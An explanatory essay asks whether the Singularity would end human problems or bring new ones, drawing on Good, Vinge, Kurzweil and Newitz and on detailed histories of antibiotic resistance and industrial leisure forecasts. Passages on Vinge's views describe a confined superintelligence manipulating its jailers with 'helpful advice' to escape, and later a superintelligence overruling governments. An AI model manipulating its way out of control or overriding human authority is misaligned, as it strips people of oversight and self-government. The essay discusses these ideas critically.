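# Would the Singularity solve human problems or create new ones?

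## What the Singularity is, and the argument that it is only a threshold

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans drive technical progress, so that older ways of predicting the future fail. Most accounts involve a superintelligence, a machine or enhanced human mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some forecasters expect the Singularity around the middle of this century, and some researchers doubt that it can happen. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that it had already begun.

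The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the Singularity's best-known advocate, predicts that it will reverse ageing and illness and end pollution, hunger and poverty, and that even death will eventually become a problem that technology can solve. On the endpoint view, the Singularity would solve the main human problems for good. Someone who holds the threshold view can accept all of Kurzweil's predictions, but expects that life after the Singularity, though very different, would still have serious problems, many of them new.

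### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not go on. Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function behaves so erratically that its values come as close as one likes to any number. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the word may be his own rather than von Neumann's. He does not mention thinking machines in the passage. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann wondering whether people would go on caring about science, since "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future".

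Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described how this could happen. The most quoted version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The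 first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Taken alone, that phrase sounds like the endpoint view. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote it tend to drop what surrounds it. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, a claim Barrat attributes to Good's worry about the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Good's "last invention" line also applies only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He expected that the machines "will create social problems", but thought they might also be able to solve them, along with the ones that microbes and people had already made. Good's longtime assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

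Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its name and most of its present shape. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- engineers build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, becomes a superhumanly intelligent entity;
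- the connection between people and computers grows so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and hardware had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge expected success within thirty years. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years. Vinge responded by giving dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

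He expected a sharp break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to their problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests changes in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such trials much faster than humans would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the lower animals, and they would create still more intelligent minds in even less time.

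Kurzweil expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to follow around 2045. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", a definition that MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) reproduces. Answering questions about the book, he explained that technical progress would then be too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates and put more weight on people merging with AI, through layers of virtual neurons that would expand the brain's computing power millions of times over. His evidence is what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. A dollar bought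 about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the second book as it did when the first came out, a doubling roughly every sixteen months.

The 2045 date is less certain than the trend behind it. Kurzweil chose the year when he expected the hardware that people produce to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that if the Singularity is a particular event, it has no obvious connection to that number. Kurzweil's forecasts for the early 2030s already sound profound and disruptive enough to count as the Singularity.

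### Stent's golden age, and why Vinge did not predict an end of problems

Vinge described the Singularity as a point at which people must discard their old models and "a new reality rules". His claim is about prediction, and he did not promise that the new reality would be free of trouble.

Vinge's paper comes closest to describing a world where history settles down when it sketches what happens if the Singularity never comes. Perhaps, he wrote, single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, and the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In that case, hardware performance would level off early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the design work needed for further gains. People would have extremely powerful computers, but no runaway growth in intelligence. They would probably see this as a golden age, but it would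 also be an end of progress. Vinge took the comparison from Gunther Stent, who wrote the 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress*. Stent himself had named the development of transhuman intelligence as one thing that would be enough to break his projections.

Vinge places the permanent plateau in the future without a Singularity. His best case for a future with one is a golden age "that also involved progress". Even there he found the philosophical problems intimidating, because a mind that lived indefinitely would have to grow until it had little in common with the person it started as. His bad cases include human extinction.

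He also rejected Good's condition about control. Vinge compared the machine to a person locked in a house with limited access to data, whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also set them free. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because the rules would make it less able than an unrestricted rival and competition would favour the rival. Whether or not these arguments hold (the first assumes a machine that wants to get out), they put a large new problem at the centre of the best-known statement of the idea.

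Kurzweil is harder to place. His 2024 book has a chapter on whether the future of jobs is good or bad and another titled "Peril", so he does not think the transition is safe. But his hopes for life after the Singularity come close to the endpoint view, and he expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

### Newitz's argument

The plainest case for the threshold view is a short polemic from 2010, io9's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, by the science journalist and novelist Annalee Newitz. Newitz's term for an invention that changes society beyond what earlier people could imagine is a Singularity-level technology. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

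1. History contains Singularity-level technologies. Newitz's examples are penicillin and the machines of industrial mass production, together with the dynamos that generated electricity.
2. Each of them solved dire problems.
3. Each also brought problems that people had not expected: infections that resist the drugs, and the pollution and misery of the factory cities.
4. The technologies of the Singularity, such as AI and machines that control matter atom by atom, will behave as the earlier ones did.
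5. So the Singularity would fix some things and cause new problems that people have not anticipated.
6. A forecast in which today's problems disappear and no new ones arise therefore has no support in history. What it resembles is heaven.

Newitz wavers on step 3. Early in the essay, the new problems are ones that might have been inconceivable before the technology existed. Towards the end, Newitz allows that people could have anticipated them, and even drawn up fallback plans, if they had not been preoccupied with heaven. If nobody could have conceived of the problems, planning would not have helped, so dreaming of paradise did no extra harm. The endpoint view is dangerous as well as mistaken only if people could have foreseen the problems, because then it distracts them from planning. Newitz's practical advice, to think about how to prevent the worst side effects, also makes sense only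 if the problems can be foreseen.

A believer in the endpoint view should challenge step 4. Penicillin could not develop its own replacement, and a factory could not redesign its chimney, but a superintelligence might be able to repair the problems it causes. Good had this in mind when he suggested that the machines could solve the social problems they created. Newitz does not address this objection, but there is a decent reply to it. Each repair would itself be a new technology with side effects, so the endpoint view has to assume either that repairs eventually come without side effects or that they always arrive before the damage does. Some of the new problems, such as who gets to give the machine its orders, may not have a technical repair at all.

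Two examples are also too few to establish a law of history. Vaccination ended smallpox for good, and it is hard to name a problem of comparable size that it created, so an endpoint for a single problem is evidently possible. The endpoint view requires the same to be true of all the main problems together, which is a far stronger claim, but the smallpox case is enough to show that step 5 is only a probable conclusion.

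Vinge's definition raises a more radical objection. If old models fail at the Singularity, then "new technologies always bring new problems" might fail too, since it is also an old model. I think this weakens the endpoint view more than it weakens Newitz's. Someone who claims not to know what comes after the Singularity can't also claim to know that there will be no serious problems, whereas someone who holds the threshold view only has to expect surprises.

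Newitz also makes an argument about wants. The essay opens with a believer who told Newitz that eating potato chips after the Singularity would bring sublime ecstasy. Newitz objects that he was only imagining a more intense version of a present pleasure. Great inventions change what people want, so much that people now work to undo effects of industrialisation that their ancestors hoped for. If that is right, there is no fixed list of human problems for the Singularity to solve, because later people will see different things as problems. Von Neumann similarly remarked that different things may come to occupy the human mind, and in Vinge's best case a long-lived mind outgrows its former self.

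### Singularities in the past

Newitz's title denies that the event will happen, but the steps above don't support the denial, because they concern only what life would be like afterwards. Newitz's io9 explainer, *What Is The Singularity And Will You Live To See It?*, defines a singularity as the moment when a civilisation changes so much that earlier generations could not comprehend its rules and technologies. Its example is a person from the year 1200 hearing an explanation of the internet. Newitz writes that, on this definition, the industrial revolution and the information age could both count as singularities. Someone who believes this cannot consistently hold that singularities don't happen, so Newitz is rejecting the idea that a singularity would lead to paradise.

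The statistician Cosma Shalizi went further in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), arguing half in earnest that the Singularity has already happened, that it was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He found all the usual marks: technology that grew exponentially and defeated long-range forecasts, a disorienting transformation of human life, and vast inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies. Programmable Mutter's *Vico's Singularity*, an essay written shortly after Vinge's death, treats the whole Singularity debate as footnotes to the perplexity that the industrial revolution caused. It suggests that people will live with AI roughly as they live with markets and bureaucracies, never fully understanding them, but moderating them where possible and setting one against another.

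Vinge would not have accepted the comparison. He thought that von Neumann had only normal progress in mind, and that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, without which there would just be a glut of technical riches. His own parallel was the rise of humankind, which is less comfortable than the steam engine. He observed that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. On that parallel the Singularity is still a threshold, but most of the new problems fall on the species that did not cross it.

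Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, thinks people can see a singularity only in retrospect. In a conversation reported in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026), he said that language was a singularity, yet nobody at the time announced that dialogue was about to reorganise society. By the same logic, the AI singularity will always be "about to happen", because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off.

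He is right about smooth exponentials. If a quantity doubles every two years, the next two years always add as much as the whole of its past, so no date stands out. A date does stand out if each step takes half as long as the one before. If the first step takes one year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the whole infinite series fits inside two years. Good's self-improving machines, with Vinge's ever shorter time scales, would behave more like this until some physical limit stopped them. Kurzweil's falling computer prices follow an ordinary exponential, and he says he does not expect rates of change to become infinite, which helps explain why his date of 2045 looks arbitrary.

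A reader of Kelly's newsletter found a gap in his argument. Water cools smoothly but still freezes at a particular temperature, and the rules by which people coordinate could likewise shift abruptly while the underlying technology improves at a steady rate. A reply, apparently written by Kelly, agreed that such a phase change could come any day, long before an intelligence explosion. The historical half of his claim is also too strong. Newitz notes that pamphlets of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were full of announcements that a new age of leisure had begun. The pamphleteers saw that something enormous was under way but were wrong about what it would bring, which suggests that the side effects are harder to spot in advance than the break itself.

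Kelly holds a version of the threshold view. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects the world to get slightly better each year without ever becoming free of problems. Haldar, in *Technium*, quotes him as saying that every new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves. The improvement he expects depends on that "almost". Newitz's essay does not compare the problems solved with those created, and the threshold view does not require that comparison, because it is compatible with a future much better than the present or with a worse one.

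### Doctorow's reply

The novelist Cory Doctorow agreed with about half of Newitz's essay in his October 2010 reply on Boing Boing, *The Singularity won't be heaven*. He thought it was right to criticize people who treat the Singularity as a scientific prediction or a social project, because they assume that technology will advance far enough to benefit them and then stop before it disrupts them. His example was the record industry, which correctly foresaw that there would be a disc reader in every room and that people would buy their music again on CD, but did not foresee that the same progress would let people copy the discs and share the contents over the internet.

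He thought the criticism did not fit the fiction. He wrote that Vinge's *Rainbows End*, Rudy Rucker's *Postsingular*, Karl Schroeder's *Sun of Suns* and the novellas he was writing with Charlie Stross are all about problems hidden in solutions. In literature, he wrote, the Singularity serves mostly as a straw man for attacking the belief that technology is a cure-all.

The novels are only a weak defence of the forecasters, because a novel needs trouble whatever its author expects of the real future. They do help show who holds the view that the Singularity is an endpoint. Vinge and Good did not hold it, the novelists wrote against it, and Kurzweil combines it with warnings. In Newitz's essay, the man with the potato chips speaks for it. Some people do hope for such an endpoint, but a critic still has to show that a given forecast depends on this view before the argument above counts against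 that forecast.

That has to happen case by case, with the same questions each time. What would the technology solve, and how good is the evidence that more intelligence is what has been missing? What new problems would it bring, and could people have foreseen them in time to act? Is the hope essentially religious, as a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* implies by calling the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and if so, does that make the forecast less likely to come true?

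## Penicillin and resistant bacteria

Penicillin is an antibiotic, a drug that kills bacteria or stops them from multiplying. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at a London hospital, discovered it in 1928, when a mould contaminated one of his culture plates and the bacteria near it began to dissolve. He failed to concentrate the penicillin, but Howard Florey and Ernst Chain succeeded about ten years later. ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics* puts American penicillin output at 650 billion units a month by the end of the Second World War.

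In the io9 essay, Newitz claims more about penicillin than the threshold view needs. Newitz grants that it cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but says that in the long term it "wound up leaving us just as vulnerable to disease", because bacteria mutated and caused nastier infections than anyone had seen. That would mean the new infections cancelled out penicillin's benefit, which can be checked against death statistics.

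### How antibiotics select resistant bacteria

Bacteria multiply by copying themselves, and the copies occasionally contain errors. In a large population, a few cells will by chance be able to survive a particular drug, for instance by making an enzyme that breaks it down.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an infection consists of a billion bacteria, and that a hundred of them can survive the dose the patient takes. The drug kills all the others. Often the immune system then kills the hundred and the patient recovers. If it doesn't, the survivors multiply without competition, and after about 23 doublings there are a billion bacteria again, nearly all of them resistant. At one doubling an hour, that takes about a day. The drug has changed the make-up of the population by killing the sensitive bacteria, without any single bacterium having adapted.

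A dose that is too weak can also lead to resistance in stages. It kills the most sensitive bacteria and spares those with slight resistance. Some of the survivors' descendants are a little more resistant, and eventually the population can survive a full dose.

Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another. Many of these genes sit on plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria, sometimes of different species. Antibiotics taken for a sore throat also act on harmless gut bacteria, and the survivors can later transfer their resistance genes to a species that causes disease. Resistant bacteria then spread from person to person, particularly in hospitals, so even a correct dose carries some risk. HealthDay's *CDC Names The 4 Most Dangerous Superbugs In The U.S* (2026) relays the advice of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency,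 to take antibiotics only when they are really needed, because each use gives germs another chance to adapt.

### Deaths from infection before and after antibiotics

In 1900 pneumonia, tuberculosis, diarrhoeal disease and diphtheria caused a third of all deaths in the United States. In 1997 pneumonia, influenza and HIV infection caused 4.5 per cent. Both figures come from CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, which also reports that life expectancy rose by 29.2 years over the century.

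Much of this improvement came before antibiotics. Tuberculosis killed 194 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 46 in 1940, when doctors still had no antibiotic to treat it. By then housing was less crowded, and cities had built sewers and begun to chlorinate their water. Economists traditionally credited rising incomes and better food for the early fall in mortality, but the Cato Institute notes that more recent reviews emphasise public health measures, especially clean water.

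The drugs then made the decline much faster. The tuberculosis death rate fell 77 per cent between 1945 and 1955, from 39.9 to 9.1 per 100,000. The previous drop of 76 per cent had taken forty years. The main new drug was streptomycin, since penicillin does not work against tuberculosis. The other improvements also continued, so not all of the acceleration is due to antibiotics.

Sulfa drugs, which were effective against bacterial infection, came into use in the 1930s, before penicillin. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* estimates that they cut American deaths from pneumonia by 17 to 32 per cent between 1937 and 1943, and deaths from scarlet fever by more than half. Yet they added only 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy, a small part of the century's gain.

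The clearest evidence of penicillin's own effect on mortality comes from Italy. Until 1947, Italians could get the drug only in limited amounts, through foreign aid or on the black market. Then it became free to anyone with a doctor's prescription. *Reductions in Mortality Rates and Health Disparities with the Introduction of Penicillin*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a sharp fall from that year in deaths from causes that penicillin can treat, such as pneumonia, scarlet fever and syphilis. Deaths from influenza, cancer and heart disease showed no such fall. Better food and housing after the war would probably have reduced deaths from influenza too, so the contrast suggests that penicillin was responsible. The journal version, *Technological Progress and Health Convergence* (2021), also reports that the drug narrowed the gap in mortality between Italy's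 regions.

### Deaths from resistance

Antibiotic resistance also causes deaths. The fullest estimates come from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, 2024), an international study in *The Lancet* that gives two measures. Deaths attributable to resistance are those that would not have happened if the drugs could have treated the same infections. Deaths associated with resistance are those that would not have happened if the resistant infections had never occurred. The attributable figure measures the harm that resistance adds, so it is the one to compare with the benefits of antibiotics.

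| Worldwide | 1990 | 2021 | 2050 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths attributable to resistance | 1.06 million | 1.14 million | 1.91 million |
| The same, per 100,000 people | 19.8 | 14.5 | 20.4 |
| Deaths associated with resistance | 4.78 million | 4.71 million | 8.22 million |
| Healthy years of life lost to resistance (attributable), per 100,000 people | 1,140 | 539 | 496 |

People are forecast to lose less than half as many healthy years per head in 2050 as in 1990. The forecast death rate is slightly higher than in 1990, which seems to support Newitz, but two-thirds of those deaths are among people aged 70 or older, in a world with many more old people.

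This study's 2022 predecessor estimated that bacterial infections killed about 8.9 million people in 2019 and attributed 1.27 million of those deaths to resistance. The newer study's estimate of deaths due to resistance that year is 1.20 million. By either estimate, roughly six in seven of the people killed by bacterial infections would have died even if every drug had still worked as it once did.

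The forecast totals about 39 million attributable deaths between 2025 and 2050, a number the World Health Organization repeated in November 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026). The number is uncertain because the researchers used models to fill in countries that had no data, and the records behind two of their five main components covered only 23 countries. A well-known review in the mid-2010s projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050, five times the present estimate of attributable deaths.

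Newer American figures need similar care. In October 2026 CDC estimated that 19 kinds of bacteria and fungi cause 50,800 deaths a year in the United States. PhillyVoice's *Superbugs are becoming a bigger public health threat, CDC warns* (2026) calls this a steep increase from the 35,000 in CDC's 2019 report, although it mentions a change of method. According to Discover's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million*, CDC says the totals are not comparable. More than a fifth of the deaths come from *C. diff*, a gut bacterium that is not usually resistant but is on the list because antibiotic use helps to cause the infections.

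### Whether people are "just as vulnerable"

Resistant bacteria kill fewer Americans than infectious diseases did before antibiotics. Even the high estimate is about 15 deaths per 100,000 people a year, while tuberculosis alone killed 194 per 100,000 in 1900 and 46 in 1940.

A comparison with 1900 also credits the drugs with the benefits of sewers and housing, so it helps to look at the period since resistance became widespread. Between 1990 and 2019, resistance slowed progress against infection but did not come close to reversing it. The GBD collaborators split the change in deaths associated with resistance over those years into its causes. The growing share of resistant infections would by itself have added 675,000 deaths a year. The falling death rate from sepsis, the organ failure that a severe infection can cause, would by itself have removed 3.09 million. Population growth and ageing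 added about 2.5 million, so the total hardly changed.

A narrower version of Newitz's claim holds up. American deaths from infection fell until about 1950 and then levelled off, as ContagionLive's *Researchers Highlight Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the US* reports, and the death rate for pneumonia and influenza stayed at about 17 per 100,000 from 1980 to 2014. Cases of NDM-CRE, gut bacteria with an enzyme that defeats nearly every antibiotic, rose by 460 per cent in the United States between 2019 and 2023, according to PhillyVoice's *A bacteria resistant to most antibiotics is causing a surge of infections* (2025). The rise started from a low base. CRE, the wider group that includes NDM-CRE, killed an estimated 1,252 hospital patients in 2023. A patient whose infection resists every drug is in roughly the position of most patients before the 1930s, when doctors had no effective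 drug for most bacterial infections.

Worldwide, resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40 per cent of the bacterium-drug combinations that the World Health Organization tracks. In 2023, one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in its system resisted standard treatment. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* cautions that 48 per cent of countries reported no data that year, and that about half of those that reported data lacked the systems to make it reliable.

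Newitz could have made a better argument by pointing to medicine's dependence on antibiotics. Surgeons replace hips and transplant organs, and oncologists give chemotherapy that weakens the immune system, on the assumption that antibiotics will deal with any infection that follows. The drugs are slowly losing their effect, and if they failed altogether, people would lose these treatments as well as the cure for pneumonia. This vulnerability is new, and it exists only because antibiotics worked so well that medicine came to rely on them.

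### Fleming's warning

Fleming knew about penicillin resistance by 1945, so it was not one of the "problems we'd never imagined" that Newitz writes technologies such as penicillin create. In *Penicillin*, his Nobel lecture that December, Fleming (1945) pointed out that it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to too little of the drug, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in the body. Doctors in New Haven, Connecticut, had first saved an American civilian with penicillin less than four years earlier.

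Fleming illustrated the danger with a Mr X, who has a sore throat, buys penicillin in a shop and takes too little of it. Mr X passes the surviving streptococci to his wife. She gets pneumonia, penicillin no longer works, and she dies. Fleming blamed Mr X and concluded that anyone who uses penicillin should use enough.

Fleming foresaw only part of the problem. He blamed doses that were too small, but proper doses also select for resistant bacteria, and he did not mention resistance genes that pass between bacteria or the use of antibiotics on farms. Following his advice would have slowed resistance without stopping it. But anyone who heard his lecture knew that using penicillin could produce bacteria it would not kill, and that the danger would be greatest if the drug became easy to buy.

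If people foresaw a side effect and it happened anyway, a failure of imagination cannot be the main explanation. The story of Mr X suggests a better one. He benefits from the penicillin, and his misuse of it harms someone else. The same is true of a patient who presses a doctor for antibiotics for a cold, which they cannot treat, or a farmer who doses a healthy herd. Each use adds slightly to resistance, and most of the harm later falls on strangers. A cleverer Mr X would understand this and might still take the tablets, so better forecasting alone would not have solved the problem, which needed rules, prices or doctors willing to refuse.

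Newitz's explanation, that people were too busy dreaming of paradise to plan, has some support. Selman Waksman, whose laboratory discovered streptomycin, wrote in 1964 that the final stage of the fight against tuberculosis seemed near. CDC's review says that success against infections led to complacency about further research. Optimism helps explain why research slackened, but it does less to explain why people kept wasting antibiotics long after resistance was well known.

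Some of the damage was unavoidable if penicillin was to be used at all, because any use selects for resistance. But foresight helped once people acted on it. The CDC reported in 2019 that prevention and infection control had cut American deaths from resistant infections by 18 per cent overall and by nearly 30 per cent in hospitals, although some of that progress was lost during the COVID-19 pandemic.

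### Smallpox

Smallpox vaccination remains the best counterexample to Newitz's rule. A decade-long campaign involving 33 countries ended the disease in 1977, and it has killed almost nobody since. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

Biology helps explain why smallpox vaccination led to nothing like antibiotic resistance. A vaccine prepares the immune system before the virus arrives, so the virus seldom builds up a large population in the body from which resistant forms could emerge. Smallpox also infects only humans, so the virus had no animal host to survive in once no person carried it. By contrast, many of the bacteria that penicillin kills live on healthy people all the time, and no campaign could remove them.

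Eradicating smallpox created a new risk. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep stocks of the virus. Countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people born since then have no immunity, and an accidental or deliberate release would be more dangerous now than in 1970. But a release might never happen, whereas smallpox infected people every year before it was eradicated.

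Few diseases have been eradicated since smallpox. In 1999 CDC thought that polio and dracunculiasis, a parasitic worm disease, might be gone by 2000, but neither was. The methods that worked against smallpox have still done a good deal to limit the harm from antibiotic resistance. Deaths attributable to resistance among children under five fell from 488,000 in 1990 to 193,000 in 2021, a drop that La Nouvelle Tribune credits to vaccination and the prevention of infections. Among people aged 70 and over, such deaths rose by about 90 per cent in the same period.

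### Could a superintelligence repair its own side effects?

Some people hope that a superintelligence would repair the harm it caused, which penicillin could not do. Fleming had a similar hope for penicillin. In his lecture, just before his warning, he predicted that chemists might alter the drug "so that all its disadvantages may be removed". Chemists altered it many times, but bacteria became resistant to the new versions too. The Pulse of NH's *Drug-resistant germs are 'growing threat' to US* quotes an expert who calls the whole history since the 1940s an "arms race".

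If new drugs always arrive before resistance to the old ones becomes common, patients will hardly notice the race between drugs and bacteria, and nobody has to win it for good. AI could plausibly make drug discovery fast enough. In 2025 James Collins's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported using generative AI to design new antibiotic compounds. In mice, one worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and another against MRSA, a resistant staph infection. The compounds may not work in people, and human trials take time whatever the drug. Still, if far more capable systems arrive, a shortage of promising molecules will probably not be the obstacle for long. Such systems might also design vaccines against the most dangerous bacteria, which would do more than new drugs to end the race.

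But someone has to pay for new antibiotics, and large pharmaceutical companies had only 60 antibiotic projects in 2026, down from 92 in 2021, according to Sabiiti's *Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa* (2026). Akankwatsa's *Pharma pulls back as antimicrobial resistance threat grows* explains that antibiotics earn less than drugs for chronic diseases because patients take them for days, while they may take a drug for a chronic disease for life. Doctors also try to reserve the strongest antibiotics for infections that nothing else will cure. This helps keep the drugs effective, but it means that a company that invented the ideal antibiotic might sell very little of it. In the Joint Economic Committee's *A Public Health Crisis and Broken Market* (2026), the committee's minority members estimate that resistance costs the United States at least $5.7 billion a year, but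 a company that prevents part of that cost cannot charge anyone for doing so.

Cheaper discovery would help, because a drug that costs less to develop can make a profit in a smaller market. New antibiotics do still reach the market. Regulators recently approved gepotidacin and zoliflodacin, the first new oral treatments for gonorrhoea in decades, according to Express Pharma's *AMR Benchmark 2026*. But discovery is only one of the costs, and AI would not increase the revenue from selling the drug. Governments could fix that without any new scientific discovery, by paying companies to keep a drug available however little of it doctors use. A bill to change how the US government pays for new antimicrobials has been before Congress since February 2026, and in October the president of the Infectious Diseases Society of America was still urging Congress to pass it.

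The GBD collaborators also ran two alternative forecasts that come close to testing the objection. In one, companies regularly release powerful new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli* and causes many of the infections that are hardest to treat. These drugs halve the group's share of the burden by 2036, which would prevent 11.1 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. In the other, countries with weaker health systems bring their treatment of severe infections up to the standard of the best 15 per cent by 2030 and improve access to antibiotics, which would prevent 92 million deaths over the same period.

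The comparison is not quite fair, because the better-care forecast includes many infections that aren't resistant, and a superintelligence might do much better than halving the burden from one group of bacteria. But even if drugs worked as well against every resistant infection from 2025 as they do against ordinary ones, that would by definition prevent the 39 million deaths that the main forecast attributes to resistance, fewer than half as many as better care would prevent.

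On the endpoint view, a superintelligence would also design the clinics, supply chains and payment schemes. Its designs might improve on the present ones, but many countries lack even the good designs that already exist. Akankwatsa reports that 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa have no registered child-friendly antibiotics, a gap due more to money and registration than to chemistry. A superintelligence could close it by making everything so cheap that no government had to choose what to fund, provided that someone shared out the savings. It could also close the gap by overruling governments, but that would be a much larger problem for their citizens than resistant bacteria.

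## Factories, electric power and the promise of leisure

Newitz's other example of a Singularity-level technology is the machinery of mass production, together with the dynamos that later powered it. Newitz writes in the io9 essay that many reformers around 1800 believed industry would solve every social problem and free even the poorest from physical work. The damage that followed was unexpected, according to Newitz, and Friedrich Engels was "completely blindsided" by what he saw in Manchester in the 1840s. Pamphlets, wage records and death registers survive from the period, so historians can check whether reformers held these hopes and whether the damage surprised people.

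### Etzler's paradise

The pamphlet that best fits Newitz's description is *The Paradise Within the Reach of All Men, Without Labour*, published in Pittsburgh in 1833 by J. A. Etzler, a German immigrant. Etzler promised to show how to create a paradise within ten years, where everyone would have all they wanted without work or payment. People would live in palaces, level mountains and cross the oceans on floating islands covered with gardens. They would escape almost every evil except death, which would come much later and distress them less. Kurzweil's hopes are similar, although Etzler relied on machines that replaced muscle rather than machines that think.

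Etzler based his case on a calculation of how much power nature could supply. A ship with about 5,000 square feet of sail in a good breeze keeps pace with a steamboat of fifty horsepower, so every 100 square feet catches roughly one horsepower. A row of sails a mile long and 200 feet high would therefore yield 10,000 horsepower. Etzler put this at the labour of 200,000 men, since a horse does the work of ten men and men must rest for half the day. One such row on every square mile of the globe would do 80,000 times the work of all the people then alive. That is about 1,500 terawatts, some 75 times what the world now uses. It is also roughly all the power in the earth's winds, so people could collect only a small part of it, but that would be plenty. For calm days, Etzler proposed pumping water up to a pond and letting it run down over a wheel when people needed power, much as engineers now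 store electricity.

Henry David Thoreau reviewed the tract in *Paradise (to be) Regained* in November 1843, when the ten years had just run out, and saw "no signs of Eden yet". He caught an error in its sums, which made the waves a hundred times as powerful as the wind that raises them. His main complaint was that Etzler aimed only at "gross comfort and pleasure", which is close to Newitz's complaint about the ecstatic potato chip. Thoreau thought that moral reform had to come first and that machinery could not make any important work easier. He was wrong about machinery, because spinning, threshing and carrying water were important work and machines later took over most of it.

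Etzler also foresaw the main social danger. One machine with a few attendants could supply thousands of families, so he warned that if single owners built such machines, the price of labour would sink "almost to nothing" and violence would follow until a new social order emerged. His remedy was an association in which both rich and poor could buy cheap shares. The publisher of the 1836 London edition added that British and Irish machinery already did the work of 600 million people, but had so far served "to enrich the few, at the expense of the many". Newitz argues that dreams of heaven keep people from planning for side effects, but Etzler had such a dream and still planned for them.

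Some people expected an age of leisure, but most serious observers did not, and many foresaw trouble, mostly over wages and work. The economic historian Robert Allen notes in *Engels' pause* (2009) that Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all expected wages to stay flat as capitalism developed. Adam Smith warned in 1776 that a man who spends his days on a few simple operations becomes as ignorant as a person can be unless the government acts to prevent it, although Newitz writes that Smith could never have imagined how industry would destroy life. By 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites were smashing machines.

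### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

A century after Etzler, John Maynard Keynes made a similar forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the slump, when many people thought that progress was over. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and that people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He based this on compound growth. Capital that increases by 2 per cent a year grows more than sevenfold in a century, and technical efficiency was rising too. He used the term "technological unemployment" for the job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he thought it a temporary phase.

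Keynes's hundred-year forecasts run to 2030. His growth forecast has already come true in Britain and the United States, even though he assumed no important wars or population increase, and the world then had the Second World War and a fourfold rise in population. His forecast about working hours failed, as full-time employees in rich countries still work about forty hours a week.

Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* blames distribution, arguing that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. This can only be part of the answer, because highly paid people also work long hours. In principle, someone on average pay who was content with the average living standard of 1930 could earn it today in well under fifteen hours a week. Few people try, partly because few employers offer such a week and partly for a reason Keynes himself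 gave. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by rising above others. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable but did not expect them to keep people at work.

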